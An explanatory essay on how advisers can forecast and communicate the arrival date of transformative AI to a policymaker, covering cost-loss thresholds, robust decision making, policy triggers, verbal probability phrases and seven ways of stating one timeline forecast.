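Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, challenges the assumption that early arrival always deserves more weight. It compares what people could achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of trying to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much the attempt reduces the risk and on how good the future would be without a takeover. The note's two authors each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying several probabilities, such as the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes.

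On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one author rated the future at 0.27 if automation came in 2035, and the other rated it at 0.068. But both rated it higher with automation in 2035 than in 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%. Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

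The Forethought note concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on early arrival. Funders should focus more on 2035, because they would have time to build organisations that could use the money well. People who want to improve what follows if there is no takeover should tentatively aim at 2045. The note acknowledges that these numbers are fragile and that the ranking might have been different on another day. Its more lasting point is that two people with the same forecast may have good reasons to prepare for different dates.

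Slow research may also keep some value if AI arrives before anyone finishes it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that capable AI systems could continue an incomplete research programme. Without a programme to continue, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If unfinished work kept a quarter of its value, the 80% in Ord's example would rise to 85%. This assumes that people can trust the AI systems to do the research well, which is part of what much safety research is trying to establish.

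### Whether better dates still help

Some people who work on AI policy think that further argument about AI timelines is of little use. Surveys and studies of trends already give reasonable grounds to think that transformative AI could arrive this century, and one more is unlikely to convince people who reject the earlier ones. Most of the necessary work is also the same for a wide range of dates. Governments need capable staff, sensible regulation and better ways to test AI systems whether they have five years or twenty-five.

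Foresight may also help less than people expect. In 2020, some researchers at OpenAI were confident that AI would soon become much better at producing text and images. One of them recalled that this had not helped them prepare much, because they could not anticipate some of the risks until they had the particular systems to examine. Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a plan that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile to begin with.

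These arguments are convincing for decisions that are far from their thresholds, like the minister's $2 billion measure. They are weaker for expensive projects whose value depends directly on the date. A technology that needs 30 years to have any effect loses more than half its value for someone whose median forecast for transformative AI is 20 years away. A foundation that divides its money between AI safety and pandemic protection might reallocate a large share if the chance of transformative AI within ten years doubled.

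The adviser can use this to decide how much effort to spend on forecasting. For each decision, the officials estimate the cost and the avoidable loss, work out the threshold, and check whether the credible estimates fall on both sides of it. If they do, a better estimate could be very valuable, as the study of the two forecasters was. If they don't, the officials can make the decision without a better estimate.

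### Testing plans against many futures

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and under deep uncertainty the minister's advisers may be unable to agree on one. *Robust decision making* is a way of comparing plans without first agreeing on the odds. Its aim is to find a plan that does reasonably well in many possible futures, even if another plan would do better in the likeliest one. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. The method repeats a series of steps, which U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* sets out for people planning for climate change:

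1. Officials and analysts agree on what they want to achieve, which plans they could follow and what they do not know.
2. They test each plan in many plausible futures, usually with a computer model.
3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They amend the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* applies the method to pollution control and also weighs costs. Protecting a plan against one group of bad futures may make it more expensive in all the others, and officials have to decide whether the protection is worth the extra cost.

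In a full study, analysts often run thousands or millions of simulations and use data-mining algorithms to find a plan's weak points, according to *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*. In a study of the Colorado River, RAND analysts tested the existing water management plan and many alternatives in 24,000 possible futures. They measured the results in 26 ways, covering water supply, energy and recreation.

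The minister's officials can do a much smaller version by hand. Suppose a retraining system costs $20 billion and takes three years to build. Once AI takes over office work, the country loses $20 billion each year until the system is ready. The officials could also spend $5 billion over two years to build only the core (the legislation, the computer systems and a small staff of instructors). The rest would cost $15 billion and take one year, and they would start it when hiring of office staff fell sharply, which is their trigger. They expect hiring to fall two years before AI takes over if change is gradual, but there will be no warning if change is sudden.

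The officials test three plans in four futures, then amend two of the plans. The table gives total spending and losses in billions of dollars.

| Plan | AI takes over in 1 year, no warning | In 10 years, 2 years' warning | In 10 years, no warning | Not within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trigger, then build everything | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Build everything now | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
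| Build the core now and the rest at the trigger | 60 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Build everything now, with emergency payments | 43 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Build the core now, with emergency payments | 43 | 23 | 33 | 8 |

For example, if the country waits and AI arrives in year 10 with two years' warning, the trigger fires in year 8 and the system is ready in year 11. The country pays $20 billion for the system and loses another $20 billion because the system is a year late.

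Building only the core works badly if AI arrives without warning, so the officials add emergency payments for people who lose their jobs. The payments cost $3 billion and take less than a year to set up, and they halve the yearly loss until the retraining system is ready. They make the plan considerably better in the two futures where it had not worked well, and slightly worse in the two where it had. The payments also help if the officials build everything now and AI arrives next year.

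Waiting still costs least if AI does not take over office work within 30 years. In that future, it costs $8 billion less than the core and emergency payments, but in each of the others it costs at least $17 billion more. Waiting could be the better choice only if the minister were at least 68% sure of that future. Her advisers can probably agree on whether anyone should be that sure, even if they never agree on a distribution.

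### Triggers and how they fail

The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues recommends this kind of planning for AI as a whole. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the study recommends that governments treat forecasts of AGI the same way. Governments would identify futures that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have received too little preparation, then work out a response to each. This advice draws on experience in other fields, because nobody has yet tested such plans against the arrival of AGI. AI language models wrote most of the study's first draft, though human researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text.

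The study separates policies by how much they depend on the date. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international negotiation would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs mainly if it arrives late. Sarma and colleagues want officials who choose a date-dependent policy to acknowledge this and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Their examples include AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI automating more than half of AI research.

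Different policies need different triggers. An AI model that can help somebody design a dangerous virus is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what models can do in tests before release. Help for workers can wait for signs such as job losses and falling wages, if the government has already done the slow work of passing laws and setting up programmes. Support for research needs no trigger, because repeatedly stopping and restarting it is expensive.

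But Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such signs as trip wires that set off a response automatically, and would use them to guide regular assessments instead. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, and no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, argue about what it means once an AI system crosses it, and then face circumstances that nobody had planned for.

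The same history could support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps governments did little because they had never committed to doing anything, in which case an assessment may only lead to another. The minister could make cheap and reversible steps automatic, such as raising unemployment payments when unemployment rises. For expensive steps, a trigger could require her to announce a decision within a fixed number of weeks.

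A trigger also has to fire early enough to leave time to build the rest of the retraining system, which takes a year. If hiring falls only six months before AI takes over, the country loses $10 billion without the emergency payments. The officials could watch for an earlier sign, such as how well AI does office tasks in tests, but earlier signs produce more false alarms.

Officials can use a version of the cost-loss rule to decide whether to act on an early sign. Suppose one appears and the core is ready. If they act on it, they spend $15 billion. If they ignore it and AI takes over without further warning, they spend the same $15 billion later and lose another $20 billion in the meantime. If AI never takes over, ignoring the sign costs nothing. They should therefore act if the chance that AI will take over is more than 15/35, or about 43%. With emergency payments in place, the extra loss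 is only $10 billion and the threshold rises to 60%, so they can wait for stronger evidence.

A trigger won't help much if too little time is left to prepare. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready by then. On that timeline, the officials would have to start immediately and concentrate on what they could finish quickly.

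### Paying for the plan and choosing the futures

A common argument for preparing early is that too little preparation would be far worse than too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. But the experts and testing laboratories that a government pays for in the 2020s will be useful in the meantime even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050.

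Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against this. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones. Early regulation may favour large companies that can afford to comply with it, and nobody can count the inventions it deters people from attempting. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread over many people and many years. The argument from unequal costs can also justify almost any precaution if the possible catastrophe is large enough.

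The cost-loss rule counts only the loss that a measure would prevent. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and the catastrophe would cause $100 trillion in damage. If the measure would prevent all of the damage, the threshold is only 0.01%, and nearly any forecast of AI would probably justify it. If it would prevent a thousandth of the damage, the avoidable loss is $100 billion and the threshold is 10%. A person who proposes an expensive precaution therefore has to explain how much it would help, as well as how terrible the catastrophe would be.

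Robust decision making does not remove the need for probabilities either. With emergency payments, the minister can build everything now or only the core. The two plans cost the same as each other if AI takes over next year, or in ten years with warning. Building everything saves $10 billion if AI takes over in ten years without warning, and wastes $15 billion if it does not take over within 30 years. She should build everything if she thinks the first of these outcomes is more than one and a half times as likely as the second. She still has to judge likelihoods, but she no longer needs to decide whether next year is more likely than ten years from now.

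The officials also judged likelihood when they chose the four futures. If they had listed five versions of a sudden arrival in ten years and only one future without AI, building everything would have looked best in most of the table, although nothing about the world would have changed. Leaving a future out has a stronger effect, because the officials then plan as if it could not happen.

Their table has at least one serious omission of this kind. Every plan depends on retrained office workers finding other jobs. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI automates a wide range of mental work quickly, comparable jobs may not appear in time to help. In that case, the $20 billion retraining system would achieve very little no matter when officials built it, and the minister would need a different way to support people who could not find work.

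## Deciding whether to give a number, and in what form

If the minister's decision does depend on when AI will take over office work, her adviser has to tell her something about the timing. "It could well happen soon" is quick to write, and nobody can ever prove it wrong. A number takes longer to produce, may rest on thin evidence and can embarrass the adviser later. Some forecasters think the adviser should still give her a number, while others think it would mislead her.

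### What people hear in "a serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

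These officials had settled on a text together and assumed they agreed. If each had first written down a percentage, they would have found the disagreement and could have argued about the evidence. The minister's advisers could make the same mistake if they all signed a paper that says "AI may well transform the economy within a decade".

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They began with eleven, decided their evidence was too poor to justify distinctions that fine, and settled on five.

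| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent also wanted analysts to stop writing "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". He kept the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

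Few of Kent's colleagues accepted this. He called his opponents "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument, which Kent conceded, was that many readers would never absorb the definitions. A CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, asked analysts and policy staff what odds they associated with various phrases. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60% among the analysts and 70% among the policy staff, but only about half of each group answered within ten points of their group's figure. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions*, studied how American intelligence estimates had expressed likelihood over 58 years and found no consistent usage. The word analysts used most often was "will", which suggests a certainty they could not have had.

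### Being answerable for a forecast

Vague words also protect the people who use them. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner complain about commentators who say something "could" happen. If it does, they can claim credit, and if it doesn't, they can point out that they only said it could.

Forecasts without dates offer the same protection. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay about warnings of AI catastrophe, guesses that in 2028 people will say AGI is taking a little longer than they thought but is still coming soon. The essay compares this to an audio illusion in which a repeating tone seems to rise forever.

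Numbers let readers see a forecast change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. An official following these figures could see the danger growing, but would have had trouble telling from Biden's phrase alone whether the president had become more worried.

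Forecasters can learn from precise forecasts too. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), Critch, an AI researcher who used to trade shares, gives the example of predicting that John will not be at a party at five o'clock tomorrow. When five o'clock comes, the forecaster remembers to check. Someone who does this regularly may discover that being angry with John makes them too sure he won't turn up. An adviser who writes that AI will "eventually" do most office work has no set time to check the forecast.

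People may judge a forecast unfairly even when it gives a number. Tetlock and Gardner point out that people tend to call a 70% forecast wrong whenever the event fails to happen, although that should occur three times in ten. The forecaster can respond by showing how often the events they gave a 70% chance happened, which is much harder to do if they only wrote "probably" each time.

Another argument is that anyone who acts has already taken a position on the date. Suppose the minister buys the $2 billion and $10 billion measures but rejects the $20 billion one. Under the cost-loss rule, these measures are worth buying if the chance that AI takes over office work within ten years is above 4%, 20% and 40% respectively, so she is acting as if that chance is between 20% and 40%. An adviser who recommended those choices while calling the date unknowable would be giving her an implicit estimate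 that she could not examine.

Yudkowsky conceded this point about himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he declined to turn his intuitions into probabilities but acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. That is a very loose estimate. People's actions limit what they can believe about the date, but rarely reveal anything more exact, and do not show that they have a particular year in mind. The minister, for example, might have rejected the third measure because she could not raise $20 billion, or chosen the other two because they did well in every future her officials tested.

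### Numbers without a method

A guess expressed as a percentage gets more respect than it deserves, because probabilities usually come from some sound method. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two computer scientists announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on that figure without asking where it came from. They think people have forgotten to ask the same question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

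Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest on forecasters' own judgement. There are no past cases to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. Forecasters' judgements also vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

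Track records can't show whom to believe, because the disputed probabilities are so small. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first would get a better Brier score.

This part of the argument does not carry over well to dates. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level tend to involve middling probabilities, which are much easier to check. Suppose that many unrelated events each have a true chance of 30%, and that one forecaster says 30% every time while another says 50%. After about 60 events, the first forecaster has roughly a 95% chance of having the better score. That is still probably more events than anyone will have for AI milestones of the same kind, though not impossibly many.

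Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting milestones is more achievable than forecasting extinction, and that someone who has predicted several AI milestones well has earned some trust about the next. But they worry that a milestone can be defined too weakly to show much about AI's effects. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this test was too weak to show even whether AI would replace workers.

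So the dates that are easiest to defend may be the least useful to the minister. She wants to know when AI will change the economy, but that question has few comparable cases and no accepted theory. The event may not have a clear date. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see from the valley that they will have to walk through it, but once the mist thickens they may disagree about whether they are inside yet. He mentions a February 2026 article in Nature that argued existing AI already counted as AGI.

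The purpose of the forecast also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. On this view, the minister needs much better support for a date if she plans to ban some kinds of AI than if she plans to fund retraining. They want each forecast to come with an account of the evidence and how the forecaster used it, so that officials can decide whether it is good enough, but they do not ask forecasters to stop publishing.

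A vague phrase such as "a grave risk" may have no more evidence behind it than "10%", and it also hides how large the speaker thinks the risk is. But numbers do not always communicate well either. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a figure they would consider extremely high. An adviser can reduce a false impression of accuracy by rounding, so that 27% becomes "about one in four", and by saying whether the figure comes from counted cases, a model or personal judgement.

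### When honest belief is a range of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians object to single probabilities because, they say, an honest person with poor evidence has no exact degree of belief to report. An adviser can sincerely say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But when asked whether AI will take over most office work within ten years, the adviser may feel that 5% is too low, that 50% is too high, and that nothing in the evidence favours 20% over 25%. According to this view, known as *imprecise probability*, the accurate answer is a range, such as "10% to 30%".

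A range of probabilities is different from the 80% interval in a timing distribution, which is a range of dates. Kokotajlo attaches an exact probability to each end of his interval. An adviser with imprecise beliefs would instead have a range of probabilities for every date, so the rising curve F(t) would become a band.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting their true belief, but assume that this belief is a single value. If the belief is a wide spread of values, the rules encourage the forecaster to report the mean, although the median might express the belief better.

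A range can be quite useful for decisions. With a forecast of "10% to 30%", the minister can still decide to buy the $2 billion measure and reject the $20 billion one. The range doesn't settle whether to buy the $10 billion measure, whose threshold is 20%, and perhaps an honest forecast can't. But she still has to decide, so she needs a rule for choosing within the range. She could take the middle, which puts her exactly at the threshold, or assume the worst and prepare.

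The ends of the range are also hard to defend. An adviser who can't choose between 20% and 25% probably can't choose between a range that starts at 10% and one that starts at 8%. A forecaster who always gives wide ranges is also as hard to hold to account as one who always says "possibly".

A reasonable compromise is to give one figure and describe how firm it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who point out that two forecasts with the same probability can have different implications for policy, depending on how sound the evidence is and how widely reasonable people differ. The adviser could tell the minister, "I'd say 20%, but well-informed people give figures from 10% to 30%, and I have no strong reason to think they are wrong." The minister then has a number for the decisions that require one and knows not to rely on it for the $10 billion measure.

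### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give a date. *If Anyone Builds It* separates "easy calls", such as that AI more capable than people is coming, from "hard calls", such as exactly when. On timing, it mainly argues that not knowing when a technology will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away, and that people may not find out how close this one is until it is too late for countries to act together. This means that anyone who insists on a date before acting will never act.

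The history of powered flight is a warning about confident dates. In 1901, a dejected Wilbur Wright predicted that flight would take a thousand years. In 1903, the New York Times put it at one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. This shows how wrong an informed person can be, but the mistake was to give a single confident answer. A forecaster who had given a 10% chance of flight within five years would have been far more useful than the newspaper, without claiming to know the year.

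Yudkowsky's 2021 essay gives other reasons for the refusal. He thinks naming particular years harms his own thinking, and fears that his stated probabilities would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He also distrusts the usual remedy of widening the interval. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the computing power of the human brain and used it to predict human-level AI around 2010. An imaginary critic in the essay says that a humble forecaster should spread the probability widely around that year. Yudkowsky answers that the brain's computing power gives no reason to centre a forecast on 2010, so widening the forecast does not fix it. He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts.

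He is right that a wide interval can make a poor estimate look respectable. The 70-year range forecast for the Atlantic current had the same fault, since it covered only the uncertainty within one model. This is a reason to compare several methods and give weight to each, as Ord does, rather than to abandon probabilities.

His own history also supports giving dates, because a person who names none gives up a chance to notice being wrong. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic estimate for the arrival of self-improving AI was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. Both dates passed without the predicted events. In the 2021 essay he gives his younger self credit for being "plainly and simply wrong" in a way that he could notice, instead of hiding behind a broad distribution.

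He also uses pandemics as a comparison. Before COVID-19, it was easier to predict that there would eventually be a global pandemic than that one would start in November 2019, and nobody could have named the month even in October 2019. But a health ministry deciding whether to buy masks that last ten years needed only the rough chance of a pandemic in that time, which is moderately difficult to estimate.

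Yudkowsky and Soares's call for urgent action seems to rely on an estimate of that middling kind. If they thought superintelligence had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century, they would presumably not be asking governments to act now. They could reply that when everyone's life is at stake, even a small chance is enough, so the exact figure doesn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that reply because it would justify almost any policy given a large enough catastrophe. Naming a minimum, such as "at least a 10% chance within ten years", could meet their objection. Yudkowsky and Soares could still refuse the hard call, and their critics would have something definite to dispute. Yudkowsky has come close to naming one at least once. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about AI forecasting, reports that he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though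 not entirely seriously.

### One forecast in seven forms

An adviser who decides to report a forecast must also choose its form. Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution for when AI will match top human experts is a good example because enough of its figures are public. Its mode is 2028 and its median is 2030. Adding up Ord's figures for presidential terms gives a 63% chance by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. The table shows what the adviser could write.

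| Form | The same forecast |
|---|---|
| Single year | "2030", or "2028" for someone who prefers the mode |
| Median with an interval | "2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050" |
| Cumulative probabilities | "27% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2030, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037" |
| Conditional date | "If it has not arrived by January 2029, the median becomes 2033" |
| Scenario in an illustrative year | A month-by-month story in which it arrives in 2028 |
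| Lower bound | "At least a 90% chance that it will not arrive before 2027" |
| Explicit unknown | "Nobody knows. It could be next year or after 2050." |

All seven are true to the distribution, but a minister who read only one of them could come away with very different plans.

### A year, an interval or several probabilities

A single year is easy to remember and repeat, which is a problem because it will probably be wrong. The chance of arrival reaches 10% during 2027 and 27% by the end of 2028, so even 2028, the most likely year, has at most about a 17% chance of being right.

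People may allow some room around a named year, but far too little. Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "four years" as "between three and five years", which in March 2026 meant roughly 2029 to 2031. Kokotajlo's distribution gives those three years combined less than a 36% chance. Ord adds that academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

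A single year fits events whose dates hardly vary, such as an eclipse or an election. It can also serve as a deadline if the adviser explains how cautious it is. If the minister wants no more than a 10% chance of being too late, she has to be ready in 2027, whereas a deadline of 2030 would leave her a 50% chance.

Adding an interval to the median shows how uncertain the forecast is and lets readers compare forecasters quickly. But many readers will picture the probability as evenly spread on both sides of the median. In this case, 40% of it lies between 2027 and 2030, and another 40% in the twenty-odd years that follow. Readers may also treat the ends of the interval as limits, although the true date has a one-in-five chance of falling outside them.

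People can mistake a median date for a deadline for useful work. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, describes people who abandon promising projects because the benefits would not peak until 2029. They forget that the event has an even chance of coming after the median date.

A wide interval may also seem useless. According to Ord, all the leading estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI collected in 2023 had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. An adviser could instead give the middle half of the distribution, which for Kokotajlo's forecast runs from about 2028 to about 2036. That sounds much more helpful, but the adviser would then have to explain that the true date has an even chance of falling outside the range.

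Cumulative probabilities are the best form for most decisions. If the minister is considering a measure that will protect the country until January 2033, she can compare the 63% probability of arrival by then directly with the measure's threshold. The gaps between the figures also show when most of the risk falls. Cumulative probabilities also let others hold the forecaster to account long before the median date. The 27% forecast for the end of 2028 will have a Brier score of 0.07 if such AI has not arrived by then and 0.53 if it has.

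The usual mistake is to read "63% by January 2033" as "63% in 2032", or to add the figures together when each later one already includes the earlier ones. A more persistent problem is that people later reduce the list to one number. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the report's "headline prediction" as a timeline centred on the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible. It is fair to criticise the median for that, but a minister who had kept the whole list would have known since 2020 that one respected forecaster saw a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI by 2031.

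For listeners who dislike percentages, the adviser can use Kent's phrases and say that such AI will probably not arrive by the end of 2028, that the chances are about even that it will arrive by 2030, and that it will probably be here by January 2037. Anyone who knows Kent's table can convert each phrase into approximate odds for its date.

### Conditions and stories

The conditional date in the table follows from the distribution alone, which puts 28% of the probability before January 2029 and 72% after it. If the AI has not arrived by then, the new median falls where the original curve reaches 64% (28% plus half of 72%), just after January 2033. The median would therefore move three years later even if the only thing anyone had learned was that the AI had not yet arrived. If the adviser explains this in advance, the minister will be less likely to think in 2029 that the forecaster is making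 excuses.

Other conditions require new forecasts. For example, the adviser can't work out from Kokotajlo's distribution what the median would be if governments limited the largest training runs. The adviser would have to ask him or estimate the effect separately. This is often worth doing when the minister can influence the condition, because she can then see how long a policy might delay the change.

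A conditional date misleads when the listener leaves out the condition. Someone who hears that the median becomes 2033 under certain conditions may repeat only "2033". The adviser can make this less likely by always giving the forecasts for when the conditions are met and when they are not, with the probability of each case.

A scenario shows how the change might happen. It can describe which companies would be ahead, what officials would notice first and how little time they might have between decisions. A ministry needs these details for a practice exercise, and a probability distribution doesn't include them. However, the story has to be set in some year, and readers easily take that year as the forecast.

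*AI 2027* is the best-known case, and people still argue about its title. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors began, his median for the sudden acceleration they describe was 2027, but by the time they published, it had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they kept the original date in the story because 2027 was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

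Detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less likely. If there is a 17% chance that the AI arrives in 2028, and the story then depends on three later events with a 50% chance each, the whole story has about a 2% chance of happening. An adviser who uses scenarios should therefore write more than one. The minister's officials might rehearse an arrival in 2028 and another in 2040, with different companies and a different government, so that nobody leaves remembering only one year.

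### A lower bound, or no date

Sometimes the minister mainly wants to know how long she can safely wait. The adviser can answer with a lower bound. Experts may be able to agree on one even when they disagree about everything else, because uncertainty about the hazard rate mainly affects the late end of the interval. If two forecasters differ only about how long the change might take, the adviser can leave that disagreement unresolved.

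Kokotajlo's lower bound was not very reassuring, because in March 2026 the start of 2027 was only nine months away. For a slower danger, such as a groundwater shortage, "not before 2044" would give officials time to plan. Some readers will mistake a lower bound for the expected date, and others will stop worrying until the bound passes. A lower bound is also a poor guide to spending, since "not before 2027" is compatible with either a 90% or a 12% chance that the change happens by 2030.

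The adviser can instead give a minimum probability, as in "at least a one-in-four chance by the end of 2028". This form suits someone arguing for a precaution, who only needs to show that the chance is high enough to justify it. It sounds more alarming than a bound on the date, so the adviser should not choose between the two forms just for effect.

The last form is to say that nobody knows. Ord imagines a forecaster explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to an intelligent policymaker, who concludes that he has no idea when it will happen. It might be next year or six presidential terms away, and there is a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even this range. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, and much better than "four years", though he admits it understates the information in the distribution.

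Saying "nobody knows" may badly undersell Kokotajlo's forecast, which gave the AI a 63% chance of arriving by January 2033. A forecaster who spread the probability evenly over the next hundred years would give it about 7%, but could also say "it might be next year or after 2050". "Nobody knows" makes the two sound alike, though they would disagree about almost every measure the minister is considering.

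"Unknown" works best when the adviser has no basis for odds, which is how Kent wanted analysts to use "possible". He hoped the word alone would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that it would stop working if analysts also used it for trivial matters. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that people hear "we don't know when" as "not for a long time". The adviser can guard against both problems by using "unknown" rarely and following it with whatever is known, such as the shortest time in which the event could happen and how long the country would need to prepare.

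### Drafting the minister's answer

The seven forms work better in combination. For this minister, the adviser might write:

"AI has about a one-in-four chance of matching top experts at nearly all mental work by the end of 2028, about an even chance by 2030, and about a three-in-four chance by January 2037. These figures are one forecaster's judgement, and other well-informed people expect this to happen later. Employers may then take years to put such systems to work."

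The last sentence is necessary because Kokotajlo forecast what AI will be able to do, and the minister asked about office jobs. If the adviser thinks adoption would take three to ten years, the chance that AI takes over most office work by 2030 is much lower than 50%, and the minister should see that estimate separately.

Kent learned that his readers had misunderstood him only because one of them happened to ask what he meant. The adviser can check for misunderstanding before the paper goes to the cabinet by asking the minister what she would tell her colleagues about the timing. If she answers "2030", the draft needs more work.

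## Weighing urgency against credibility

A campaigner might object that the adviser's draft won't make anyone act quickly. Officials might only discuss "about an even chance by 2030", whereas "AI will take your job by 2030" might get a retraining bill through parliament this year. But if 2030 passes quietly, the minister's opponents will quote the slogan back at her, and people may take less notice of the next warning. Whether to use the sharper date depends on how much a date moves people to act and how much harm a missed one does. Researchers have studied both questions, but the results aren't clear-cut.

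### Whether a nearer date moves people

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested the campaigner's assumption on 2,440 American adults. In March 2024 they gave three groups a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, and a control group saw no date. Everyone then said when they expected automation, how worried they were about losing their jobs, and whether they supported policies such as limits on automation.

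UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the dates barely changed people's views on policy. The release is inconsistent about worry. In one place it reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but elsewhere it reports a significant increase only among people who read "2060", perhaps because they found that date easier to believe. Neither version suggests that a near date would lead voters to protest.

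The experiment is a weak test because participants read only one paragraph in a survey, while a real campaign repeats its date for months. A minister writing a budget may also respond to a date more than a voter does. But the campaigner needs some evidence that the more precise date would work, and this experiment provides very little.

### Games with an uncertain danger point

People who share a danger also have to guess whether everyone else will do their part. Economists study this with a game in which players put their own money into a common fund, and all lose if the fund falls short of a threshold.

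Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran such a game with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range centred on 150, and a computer picked the exact number at random after they had finished. Before buying, players announced how much they intended to give, but these pledges weren't binding. Ten groups played each version.

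| Threshold | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one group had a 7% chance of escaping | 18% |

The sudden drop between the second and third rows comes from each player's incentives. Suppose the range is 145 to 155 and the group is about to buy 155 chips, enough to be completely safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, so she gains €0.95. But this creates a 10% chance that the group falls short, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she should buy the chip. If the range is 140 to 160 and the group is about to buy 160, holding back one chip adds only a 5% chance of disaster. That costs her €0.75 on average,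 so she should keep her money, and the other players have the same incentive. The incentive changes when the range is about 15.8 chips wide, and the students' behaviour changed where the theory predicted.

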